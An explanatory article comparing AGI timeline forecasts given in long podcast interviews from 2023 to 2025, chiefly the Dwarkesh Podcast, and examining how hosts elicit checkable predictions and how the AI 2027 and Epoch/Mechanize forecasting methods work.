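# Long podcast interviews on when AGI will arrive, 2023–2025

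## The interviews, the people and the dates they gave

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly what a human can across most cognitive work. Between 2023 and 2025, much of the public debate about when it would arrive took place on podcasts, where researchers gave a year or a probability and defended it, often for two or three hours. Their answers ranged from about 2027 to 2045 and later.

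In April 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast released two of these interviews two weeks apart. Three of the four guests had forecast AI for a living, and their dates differed by about eighteen years. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and now directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presented a scenario named *AI 2027*. It has AGI arriving in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028, through an "intelligence explosion" in which AIs take over AI research and accelerate it. The second interview's guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had just left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Erdil told Patel that an AI able to replace a remote worker completely would come around 2045. Besiroglu thought it would take about five years, or a fifth,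 less.

### The programmes

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the programme, interviewed the two pairs separately and introduced the second conversation as a totally different scenario from the first. He also asks guests about earlier guests' arguments. In 2023 he asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether the intelligence explosion modelled by an earlier guest, Carl Shulman, made sense to him. In April 2025 he put the views of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 2024 guest, to Erdil and Besiroglu. Listeners can therefore follow one dispute across two years of episodes, but the absent guest cannot correct the paraphrase or object that he was forecasting something else.

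The interviews vary widely in length. Patel talked with Shulman for eight hours and split the interview into two parts, while the episode with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind runs 44 minutes. Patel is also not a detached interviewer. He disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, and he introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend.

Erdil and Barnett (2025), two colleagues who disagree, questioned each other in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away*, an episode of Epoch AI's own podcast, Epoch After Hours. This was about three weeks before Erdil's appearance with Patel. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, interviews one guest at a time. Its interviewer Luisa Rodriguez went through *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo after playing listeners a half-hour summary.

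### The terms

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most of that learning happens in pre-training, the first and largest stage, when the network works through trillions of fragments of text and adjusts itself to better predict what comes next. Further training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage can take little computing power. Patel estimated that turning a pre-trained model into ChatGPT took about 1% more.

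In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did on the rewarded attempts more likely in future. Developers use RL, among other things, to build agents, which are AIs that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only replying. Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat that an agent is like a remote worker who happens to be virtual.

A timeline is a forecast of when some stated capability will arrive. A careful one is a probability distribution over the years in which it might arrive. Legg published one in a 2011 blog post, which Patel read back to him twelve years later in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The post gave human-level AGI a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls away in a long tail. The peak, or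 mode, is the most likely single year, and the tail of late dates makes the average, or mean, later than the mode. If the curve starts in 2011, Legg's two figures imply even odds of arrival by about 2027, with a one in ten chance before 2021 and a one in ten chance after 2036.

In the interview, Legg said only that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He predicted that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, even though his estimate left an equal chance of AGI arriving later or not at all. Kokotajlo likewise told Patel that the *AI 2027* scenario was something like a median guess and could be wrong in either direction. By the time he spoke to Douthat, his own guess had moved later, to 2028.

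### Who said what

The main forecasts, with the event that each guest had in mind, were these:

| Interview | Guest | Employer at the time | Date stated | What was to happen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Carl Shulman | Open Philanthropy (adviser); Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | No single year; probability concentrated in the next ten years | AI capable enough to drive an intelligence explosion |
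| 8 August 2023 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Possibly in two or three years (2025–2026) | A model that seems like a generally well-educated human through an hour's conversation |
| 26 October 2023 | Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can |
| 31 October 2023 | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy |
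| 4 June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Had left OpenAI; starting an investment firm | 2027 | AGI, good enough to serve as a drop-in AI researcher |
| 28 March 2025 | Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI | Erdil: about 35 years (2060). Barnett: 10 to 15 years (2035–2040) | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running |
| April 2025 | Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo | Independent writer; AI Futures Project | 2027, then 2028 | AGI, with a superhuman coder as the first milestone; then potentially superintelligence |
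| April 2025 | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | Erdil: around 2045. Besiroglu: about 2040 | AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker can |
| 17 October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs, his own start-up | About a decade | AGI |

Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, summed up the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's date as scaling plus "unhobblings", meaning larger training runs and the removal of whatever keeps a model from using its existing abilities, such as a lack of context about the task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the four-and-a-half-hour interview focused on what AGI would bring about and largely took its early arrival for granted. Sixteen months later, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a more cautious estimate, which Patel used as the episode's title, "AGI is still a decade away".

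Some guests disagreed about how AGI would be reached. In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, appeared on Patel's podcast with Mike Knoop to launch a million-dollar prize for AI that could solve a set of abstract puzzles. Chollet argued, in *Francois Chollet*, that LLMs will not lead to AGI. If he is right, extending the trend in language models cannot give a date for it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection in 2025. In November of that year Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise much worse than people do. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both of Anthropic, took the other side in 2025, arguing that reinforcement learning could go a long way.

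An average of the dates in the table would not represent expert opinion, because Patel picked guests who had something to say about AGI. Shulman conceded to Patel, in the second half of their interview, that his views were contrarian and that surveys of AI researchers gave dates several decades later. He added that respondents' answers changed with the wording of the question, which suggested to him that most had not thought hard about them. Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus were already much closer to his view. According to Alexander, their estimate fell from about 2050 in 2020 to 2030 by April 2025. The guests may also be unusual in their views on how AGI will be reached. According to the write-up *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, most AI experts appear to share Chollet's doubt that scaling LLMs will lead to AGI.

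The table only partly supports the cynical view that people with money in AI promise it soon. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, Aschenbrenner was starting a firm to invest in AGI, and both gave early dates. But Kokotajlo gave one just as early after risking millions of dollars in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Among the guests who gave a date for AI's abilities, Erdil and Besiroglu gave the latest, even though their company aims to automate work.

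### Different finishing lines

Several of the disagreements shrink when the last column is considered. In *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, gave his estimate of 40% by 2040, and Patel replied that Amodei's date was much sooner. But Amodei's date was for a model that could hold a convincing conversation for an hour. He had warned Patel that a model might pass that test and still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, although he suspected that all these thresholds would be reached within a few years.

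Christiano's forecasts of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 were for having a Dyson sphere within reach, which he took to mean something like a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For that to happen by 2030, he reckoned, AI would need to be doing human jobs in three or four years. His 15% therefore implies at least a 15% chance of AI doing human jobs by about 2027, the year in Kokotajlo's title, which is much sooner than "40% by 2040" suggests. Christiano said he had not revisited his figures for six or nine months, and when Patel made him rebuild the forecast from its parts, it came out nearer 60% by 2040. He did not know which number he would endorse on reflection.

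In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel to watch for AI that raises the productivity of AI researchers by 50 or 100%, a threshold he deliberately set below human level. A system with obvious weaknesses could reach it by doing the easy parts of the work in enormous quantity, whereas an AI that matched people in every respect would come "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". His ten-year window is therefore a forecast of when the intelligence explosion starts. He based it on how quickly companies were increasing the computing power used for AI. If they cover about half of the plausible remaining range in a decade, he argued, then about half of the probability belongs in that decade, and afterwards the pace must drop because nobody can redirect resources at that rate for long.

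A single forecaster's date can also move by years depending on what is being forecast. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg later split his target in two. He still gave even odds by 2028 for minimal AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI, which can also produce feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. Erdil's two answers in the spring of 2025 were further apart. He expected the complete remote worker around 2045 and growth above 5% a year about 2060. Barnett, the more bullish of the two colleagues, was unsure that even a cheap AI as good as humans at everything would push growth past 30%.

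The April pairs also had different events in mind. Kokotajlo's first milestone is a superhuman coder. As he described it to Patel, the AIs have more or less solved programming in the first half of 2027 but still lack research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. They begin to carry out AI research unaided around the middle of the year. Besiroglu had said that the date depended on whether a remote worker's replacement must do most things or all of them. Erdil chose all, a standard that AI could take years to meet after superhuman coders were already at work.

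Yet using a common definition barely narrows this gap. Kokotajlo described superintelligence to Rodriguez as AI that is smarter than the smartest humans at everything, which would also meet Erdil's standard, and the scenario has it potentially arriving in 2028. By the standard of "literally everything", the two pairs' dates are 2028 and 2045, which leaves seventeen of the eighteen years. The remaining gap depends on what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. Alexander and Kokotajlo expect it to speed up the research that is still needed, while Erdil and Besiroglu do not find such an explosive speed-up plausible.

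## How an interviewer gets a checkable forecast out of a guest

A forecast is checkable only if people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it came true. It needs an event, a standard for judging it and a date, and preferably a probability. Guests rarely start with all of these. Patel usually begins by settling what the guest is forecasting. He then replaces the general term with an everyday task, puts a date on the task and asks what would change the guest's mind. Later, he raises the guest's objections with the next guest.

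### From a definition to a task

Early in his interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel asked when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI that a firm could put into a remote employee's job without any special set-up. Erdil said 2045, and the standard for that date became "literally everything" only because Besiroglu questioned the term. If nobody asks during the interview, someone has to define the term later. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but not precisely enough for anyone to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a more precise version that events could prove wrong, and puts its probability at around 6%.

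A forecast for 2045 cannot be checked for twenty years, so Patel looks for smaller tasks that should come sooner. Many of them involve computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In April 2025 Patel asked Kokotajlo how good AIs would be at this by the end of the year. Kokotajlo expected the basic mouse-click errors to be mostly gone, but did not expect AIs to work alone for long periods. Patel then asked whether an AI could organise a happy hour at his office, which would mean inviting the right people and ordering food, perhaps half an hour's work. Kokotajlo thought something would exist that could "kind of do that, but unreliably", and that somebody would post online about an agent that had run their party. The example made his view easy to picture, but the forecast is hard to score because Patel did not ask how often the agent had to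 succeed, so one lucky demonstration would satisfy it.

A dated task can also fail to test a disagreement. Erdil cited current systems' inability to book a flight properly as a sign of how weak they were. Patel asked how much it would change his mind if they could do it by the end of 2026. Erdil replied that he expected it by the end of 2025 and that it would mean little, since hardly anyone's job consists of booking flights. Patel objected that the rest of computer work is just more things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that, by that reasoning, everything people do is just moving parts of their bodies, and the difficulty lies in putting the movements together. Both men expected AI to book flights, so seeing it happen could not show which of them was right about jobs.

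Patel got further when he asked Besiroglu and Erdil what they would want to see before deciding that they had been wrong. Besiroglu named a revenue threshold and a test in which an AI would have to download an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online games shop, and play it to the end. The game would have to be newer than the AI's training data, so that the AI could not have read any guides to it. Erdil had just explained why that matters by pointing out that Anthropic's model Claude could tell a player how to get out of a cave in *Pokémon Red*, yet had spent 48 hours stuck there itself. The game is a better test than the flight because success would count against the person who proposed it, but nobody put a date or a probability on it.

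### Will AI do my taxes?

Patel pressed hardest for a commitment in May 2025, when he interviewed Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. Douglas worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Bricken on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Both had been on the programme a year earlier. Patel wished they had recorded predictions then, and Bricken told him to "hold us accountable."

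Patel suspected that computer use was where language models had been in 2007, when researchers had the basic idea but still lacked most of the techniques and computing power. Douglas thought it was much closer to working. He saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, where AI was already improving quickly, except that success in computer use was slightly harder to turn into a training signal. So Patel asked him to predict what AI would be able to do by May 2026. He asked whether it could apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, selecting the right photo for them. Douglas said "Totally," and gave the same answer about booking flights.

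Douglas brought up taxes, and Patel specified that the AI would go through every receipt, look at his Amazon account without help and decide which purchases were business expenses. Douglas said it would happen "if someone at one of the labs cares about it".

Patel replied, "That's not a real prediction." Bricken disagreed, arguing that the task was not very hard and somebody only had to connect the pipes. Patel asked whether anyone would. Bricken said people might not bother to automate a yearly chore, and Patel told him he was evading the question.

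Patel was right to object, because if AI could not do taxes in May 2026, Douglas could say that no lab had cared enough, and nothing could prove him wrong. Patel instead asked for a probability that already took the labs' interest into account. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab will bother, and an 80% chance that it will then succeed, should give 24% for AI doing taxes, plus any chance that a model could manage without special training.

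Neither guest gave a number. Pressed on smaller pieces of the job and on a later date, they did commit themselves to the following:

| Deadline | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Apply three successive effects in Photoshop | Yes (Douglas) |
| May 2026 | Book a flight | Yes (Douglas) |
| May 2026 | Click through TurboTax, a tax-filing program, and fill in the boxes | Probably (Douglas); yes (Bricken) |
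| May 2026 | Do Patel's taxes alone, with a high degree of trust | No (Douglas) |
| End of 2026 | Reliably fill out receipts for company expense reports | "Absolutely" (Douglas) |
| End of 2026 | Tell the user which items it is unsure about | Yes, though doing so all the time would be tricky (Douglas) |
| End of 2026 | The whole tax job, including judging what counts as a business expense | Only if someone cares enough to train a model on the tax code (Douglas) |

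The first deadline has passed, and the second runs to the end of 2026.

Patel asked whether AI would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, but Douglas's "absolutely" was about expense reports, a much easier job. When Patel pressed him about doing the taxes in full, Douglas repeated his condition and added that the model would get them wrong. He then asked what share of Americans' tax returns Patel would get wrong if he did them all. Patel said he would get the median one right and was asking only that of the AI. This was a usable standard, but Douglas never said whether the AI would meet it.

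Patel inferred from the condition that even at the end of 2026 a model would not be able to do jobs that nobody had trained it to do. That limit matters far more to a forecast of AGI than whether a model can do taxes, because an AI that needs separate training for each job can replace workers only as fast as developers build the training. Bricken disagreed, saying that in May 2026 an agent probably could do taxes without specific training, but Douglas kept returning to what the labs chose to train.

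In June, Patel (2025) published an essay on his own timelines that made the forecast firmer. According to the essay, Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes. The AI would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which receipts were business expenses, ask for approval on doubtful ones and file the user's US tax return, Form 1040. The request for approval matches what Douglas had said, but the essay left out his condition and his remark that the model would get the taxes wrong, and it added the Slack messages, the invoices and the filing.

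Patel wrote that he would bet against this forecast, though neither guest had quite made it. His own forecast was much easier to score. He would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. Douglas's actual answers are compatible with that bet, so the two may have disagreed less than the essay suggests.

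A well-specified task also lets other people compare their forecasts. One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied beneath Patel's essay that the tax job roughly matched the scenario's superhuman coder, which he now expected in early 2028. His timeline and Patel's were therefore fairly similar up to that point. The only serious disagreement he could find was over how soon AI would learn on the job as people do.

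### One question for both sides

In the scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander defended, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers are at work while the supply of computing power lags far behind. Patel doubted that so many extra researchers would help much. He pointed out that although people said one Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons were not worth 400,000. He asked whether there was a historical case in which output had grown extremely fast even though one input to production had grown much faster than the others.

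Kokotajlo gave the Industrial Revolution as an example, warning that he was making up the answer as he went. Before it, population and capital such as farms and houses had grown together. Afterwards capital grew much faster than population, and the economy grew with it. The example does show that growth can continue when inputs grow at different rates. But population kept growing, and other things changed besides capital. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu two weeks later, Besiroglu used the same event to argue the opposite. He compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which would leave out the simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

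Patel asked them a more concrete version of his question too. He wanted to know whether countries at war that needed more bombers but had run out of aluminium had managed to build them, or had kept hitting the same bottleneck. Erdil thought that materials were the wrong comparison, because a country can build aircraft from worse metals and burn more fuel. He said other pairs of inputs are much harder to substitute for each other, such as labour and capital, or the quality of an army's leadership and the number of its soldiers. An excellently led army of 100 people will not get very far. Patel suggested King Leonidas at Thermopylae as a counterexample, and Erdil replied that Leonidas's side had lost.

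Patel's questions to both sides at least showed where they lacked evidence. Neither side had produced the historical case he wanted, and he did not mention Kokotajlo's answer to Erdil. Erdil's army example illustrates what a bottleneck is but does not show how soon one would stop AI research. Erdil had said that the open question was how far software could improve before the nearly fixed stock of chips held it back. He said people have poor intuitions about this because nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its computing power. Besiroglu said that some laboratories give different teams different amounts of computing power, but that as far as he knew none had published the results.

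Patel also told Douglas and Bricken that Erdil and Besiroglu expected progress to slow after about 2030, when developers could no longer keep multiplying the computing power used in training. Douglas agreed that if AGI does not arrive while computing power is growing this fast, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls. The two pairs therefore differed mainly over how much remained to be solved before AGI could arrive.

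### What the papers add, and what they lack

In writing, the one-input question can have a number attached. *GATE* (2025) is a mathematical model, which Erdil helped to build at Epoch AI, of how automation by AI would affect the economy. One of its settings, the substitution parameter ρ, governs how far plenty of one kind of labour can make up for a shortage of another. In simplified form, if the economy has *n* equally important tasks and *L* is the labour devoted to each, their combined contribution is

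T = ((L₁^ρ + L₂^ρ + … + Lₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

Suppose that every task starts with one unit of labour, that ρ is −0.5 and that AI then supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, those tasks now add nothing to the sum, which leaves an average of 2/3. Raising 2/3 to the power of −2 gives 2.25. The total contribution of labour is therefore only 2.25 times as large, because the other tasks still have one unit each. The gain is about 1.9 times at *GATE*'s default ρ of −0.65. Across the range that users can choose, it runs from about 1.1 times at −5 to 7.6 times at −0.2. Erdil's army corresponds to a strongly negative ρ.

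This does not answer Patel's question either, because Epoch AI took its default from estimates for the whole economy, and AI research may be different. Epoch AI also concedes in the paper that a single constant is a very simple way to represent how human and AI labour combine, and that the real relationship will probably change over time. Another setting that matters is what happens to workers whose tasks AI has taken over. By default, they move freely to tasks AI cannot do, which loosens the bottleneck. The alternative setting removes them from the labour force.

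*GATE* shows how much the result depends on assumptions that a speaker can leave unstated. For instance, users must also choose how far software improvements could ever stretch a given amount of computing power, anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times. But the model does not commit anyone to a date, because different settings give different dates, while Erdil gave his date of 2045 in an interview.

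The two technical supplements to *AI 2027* give dates and the uncertainty around them. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) said a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also complete coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland's overall median for this was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and a group of professional forecasters arrived at 2033. The models behind these forecasts made 2027 one of the most likely single years, but all three overall medians were later. Kokotajlo had told Patel that the scenario was something like a median guess, so a listener would hardly have expected these medians to be up to six years later.

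On air, Kokotajlo quoted from memory how much AI would speed up progress in algorithms at each stage. He gave 5 times for the superhuman coder, 25 times for the superhuman AI researcher and somewhere between hundreds and 1,000 times for the superintelligent one. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the same first two figures in *Takeoff Forecast*, and 250 for the third. He did not convey how wide their range of dates for superintelligence was. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date is April 2028, but the 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. He did tell Patel that at each stage they were "just making our best guesses", and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

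Papers are also easier to correct. Lifland and Jurkovic published the code for their simulation, and after criticism from readers, Lifland moved the medians of his two models two years later, to 2029 and 2030. An interviewer can get some of this benefit by working from the document. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland went through the *AI 2027* model topic by topic, including how fast the length of tasks AIs can complete is growing and how superhuman coders would lead to superintelligence.

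Still, anyone with receipts can check the tax forecast, while only someone inside an AI company could tell whether the superhuman coder had arrived, because the definition depends on the company's computing budget and best engineer. A writer can also leave out an awkward question without readers noticing, but Douglas's listeners heard him return to his condition.

### Two forecasters without a host

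On Epoch After Hours, Erdil and Barnett had no interviewer, but they made their forecasts comparable by agreeing at the start on the 5% growth threshold. Erdil guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20 years, and Barnett immediately corrected him to 10 to 15. Later, Barnett misunderstood a point about chess and Erdil stopped him, which Patel's absent guests cannot do.

Barnett also asked Erdil how his current forecasts compared with those he had published in November 2023, in a written dialogue with Kokotajlo and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about the labs' revenue. He had cut his estimate of the time until an AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

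Barnett, unlike Patel, then asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way" and adopt Barnett's date now, if every revision he made brought his own date closer. The reasoning is that a forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should already have made it. Erdil answered that he had not revised his estimate often enough to show a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away, and Barnett himself had started with a date late this century. They may have started with different dates and both moved them closer.

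The drawback of a debate between colleagues is that they already agree on a lot. Erdil and Barnett both expected AI's main value to come from ordinary work across the economy, and neither could see why people found Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" compelling. Barnett admitted he was not sure what Amodei meant by some of his forecasts. Nobody was there to explain or defend them, although by Erdil and Barnett's own estimate, Barnett's views were as far from Amodei's as from Erdil's.

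### Friends, money and unchecked figures

Patel chooses his guests, and many of them know him and one another. He introduced Douglas and Bricken as good friends. He had written a blog post about AI corporations with Erdil and Besiroglu, and Erdil had been his history tutor for a series of lectures on the programme. Patel has also disclosed an investment in Mechanize. The episodes also carry ads from the AI industry. Google advertised its Gemini model on the Mechanize episode, and Scale, which supplies data to AI labs, sponsored all three of these interviews in the spring of 2025. Patel still argued with his guests, and he pressed Erdil and Besiroglu at length.

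The closeness makes agreement among the guests weaker evidence than it looks. Douglas, Aschenbrenner and Patel, for example, did not independently conclude that AGI would become less likely each year once computing power stopped growing so fast. When Douglas accepted this view, he mentioned that a conversation he had with Aschenbrenner had become a section of Aschenbrenner's essay series, titled "this decade or bust". A few weeks later Patel used the same phrase for his own view.

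Nobody checks figures during a conversation. Erdil said "around 2045", which was twenty years away, but Patel asked why it should take another thirty, and Erdil did not correct him. The opening section of the published transcript has the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil may not have had a settled number, since about three weeks earlier, on Epoch After Hours, he had given thirty years for almost the same capability.

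Later in that interview, the three men tried to remember what Amodei had predicted in 2023. They settled on AGI within two or three years, and Patel remarked that Amodei had not been very well calibrated. But Amodei's forecast had been for the hour-long conversation, not AGI. Patel also misreported a survey about how much researchers depend on computing power. He told Kokotajlo and Alexander that AI saved one researcher some 24 hours a week in unfamiliar areas of work, and later told Erdil and Besiroglu a very similar story in which the saving was 24 to 36 hours.

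Small slips like these can have large effects when someone calculates with them. While discussing how many AI workers the world's chips could support, Patel recalled a paper's estimate that people think at ten tokens, or fragments of text, a second. Douglas had not seen the paper but agreed to assume the figure was right. He had just estimated that one advanced chip could produce 1,000 tokens a second, so each chip now counted as 100 people. Patel had started from one person per chip, which gave 100 million AI workers in 2028, and the new figure raised that to ten billion. Both men noted that this assumed an AI's tokens were equivalent to a person's, but neither questioned the estimate of ten tokens a second.

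Inconsistencies are easier to spot when reading a paper than when listening to a three-hour conversation. *GATE*, for example, gives the default limit on how far software can improve as 10,000 times in its table of settings and 100,000 times in the explanation below it, and a reader can compare the two. Patel publishes full transcripts, so anyone who wants to hold a guest to a forecast can start there.

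## Two ways to reach a date: AI 2027's milestones and the Epoch founders' missing capabilities

Both pairs of April guests reached their dates by listing what AI could not yet do and estimating what each missing capability would require. Kokotajlo and his colleagues measured the remaining work in years of human research, which AI would then shorten, while Erdil and Besiroglu measured it in computing power, which they expected to become scarce.

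### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also decides which experiments to run and matches the best human researcher at thirty times the speed. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead at every cognitive task.

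For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then divided that time by the speed-up from AI, which keeps rising during the step. Their simulation draws these inputs from wide ranges. The table uses only their central guesses and assumes the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each human-year of work completed.

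| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

The calendar times add up to about ten months, close to the published median of about a year. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the work would take well over a century without the speed-ups. The human-only times are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland got four years by imagining what a superhuman coder might lack, such as practice at research or some new scientific idea. For the last step, their 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

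### Dating the superhuman coder

All of this starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, a date that Lifland and Jurkovic supported with two models. The simpler one extends a trend in AI's time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour.

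In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work on METR's tasks, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031.

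Yet both men's median in the original model was 2027, partly because the model included AI speeding up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The model also assigned a 40 to 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve alone, it takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 37 to reach Lifland's, which is a horizon eighty times as long.

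This happens because the shrinking doubling times have a finite sum, even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had examined the code made this a main point of a long critique. An AI that started with a horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder by the same deadline, even if the job needed a horizon of a trillion years. The critic also objected that there was little evidence for the 10%, and that the simulation treated it as certain.

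Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model. They still thought some acceleration was plausible, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They added that Lifland's revised models still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027. Even someone who was confident that horizons have no built-in acceleration, but accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance above 10%.

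The reply makes a reasonable case for some acceleration, but none for 10% per doubling, an assumption that accounted for much of the early date. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the forum user tdko noted that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the accelerating line on the *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of that year. In December the forecasters disclosed a coding error that had made the model's median about nine months too early. That month they also replaced the model with *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later. But by November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

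Lifland and Jurkovic's second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, probably in 2026, and then added time for everything else the job requires. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without ready-made feedback, three for large codebases and so on. His central guesses add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The guesses of the professional forecasters at FutureSearch for the same list add up to about 75 months. They endorse the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, although it gave them a median of January 2032.

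A list like this can also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. Someone replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but concedes that people once thought chess would require AGI. The same objection could apply to Erdil and Besiroglu's method, which also depends on a list of what is missing.

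### One capability for every thousandfold

Erdil told Patel that nobody can find the date of full automation by extending a trend. AI had automated so little of the economy, he said, that extending the trend would put full automation centuries away, which he did not believe. He preferred to ask how many big abilities AI had gained in the past 10 or 15 years, and how many it still lacked.

Besiroglu counted the major capabilities AI had gained over about a decade, as the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to do abstract reasoning, including coding and maths. That is roughly one major capability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. He suggested that AI might still lack coherence over long periods, the ability to act autonomously and a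 full understanding of images, sound and other media.

At the old rate, three more capabilities would need about nine more orders of magnitude of computing power. Besiroglu thought that only three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable fraction of world output. That is enough for one more capability and leaves a shortfall of five or six orders of magnitude. If computing power kept growing about tenfold a year, it would reach Besiroglu's limit around 2029. It would then have to grow tenfold about every three years for the other two capabilities to arrive by Erdil's date of 2045. Erdil did not derive 2045 this way, but the calculation shows how a short list of missing capabilities can lead to a date two decades off.

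The weak step is deciding what counts as one capability. If games, language, reasoning, coding and maths count as five, each took about two orders of magnitude of compute. Suppose also that coherence and autonomy count as one, since an AI that loses track of its plan cannot work alone for long. The two missing capabilities would then need about four orders of magnitude, close to what Besiroglu thought affordable. Keeping his three past capabilities but assuming that five are missing gives about fifteen. The method provides no way to choose between these counts, and Besiroglu put a "maybe" in front of most of the items.

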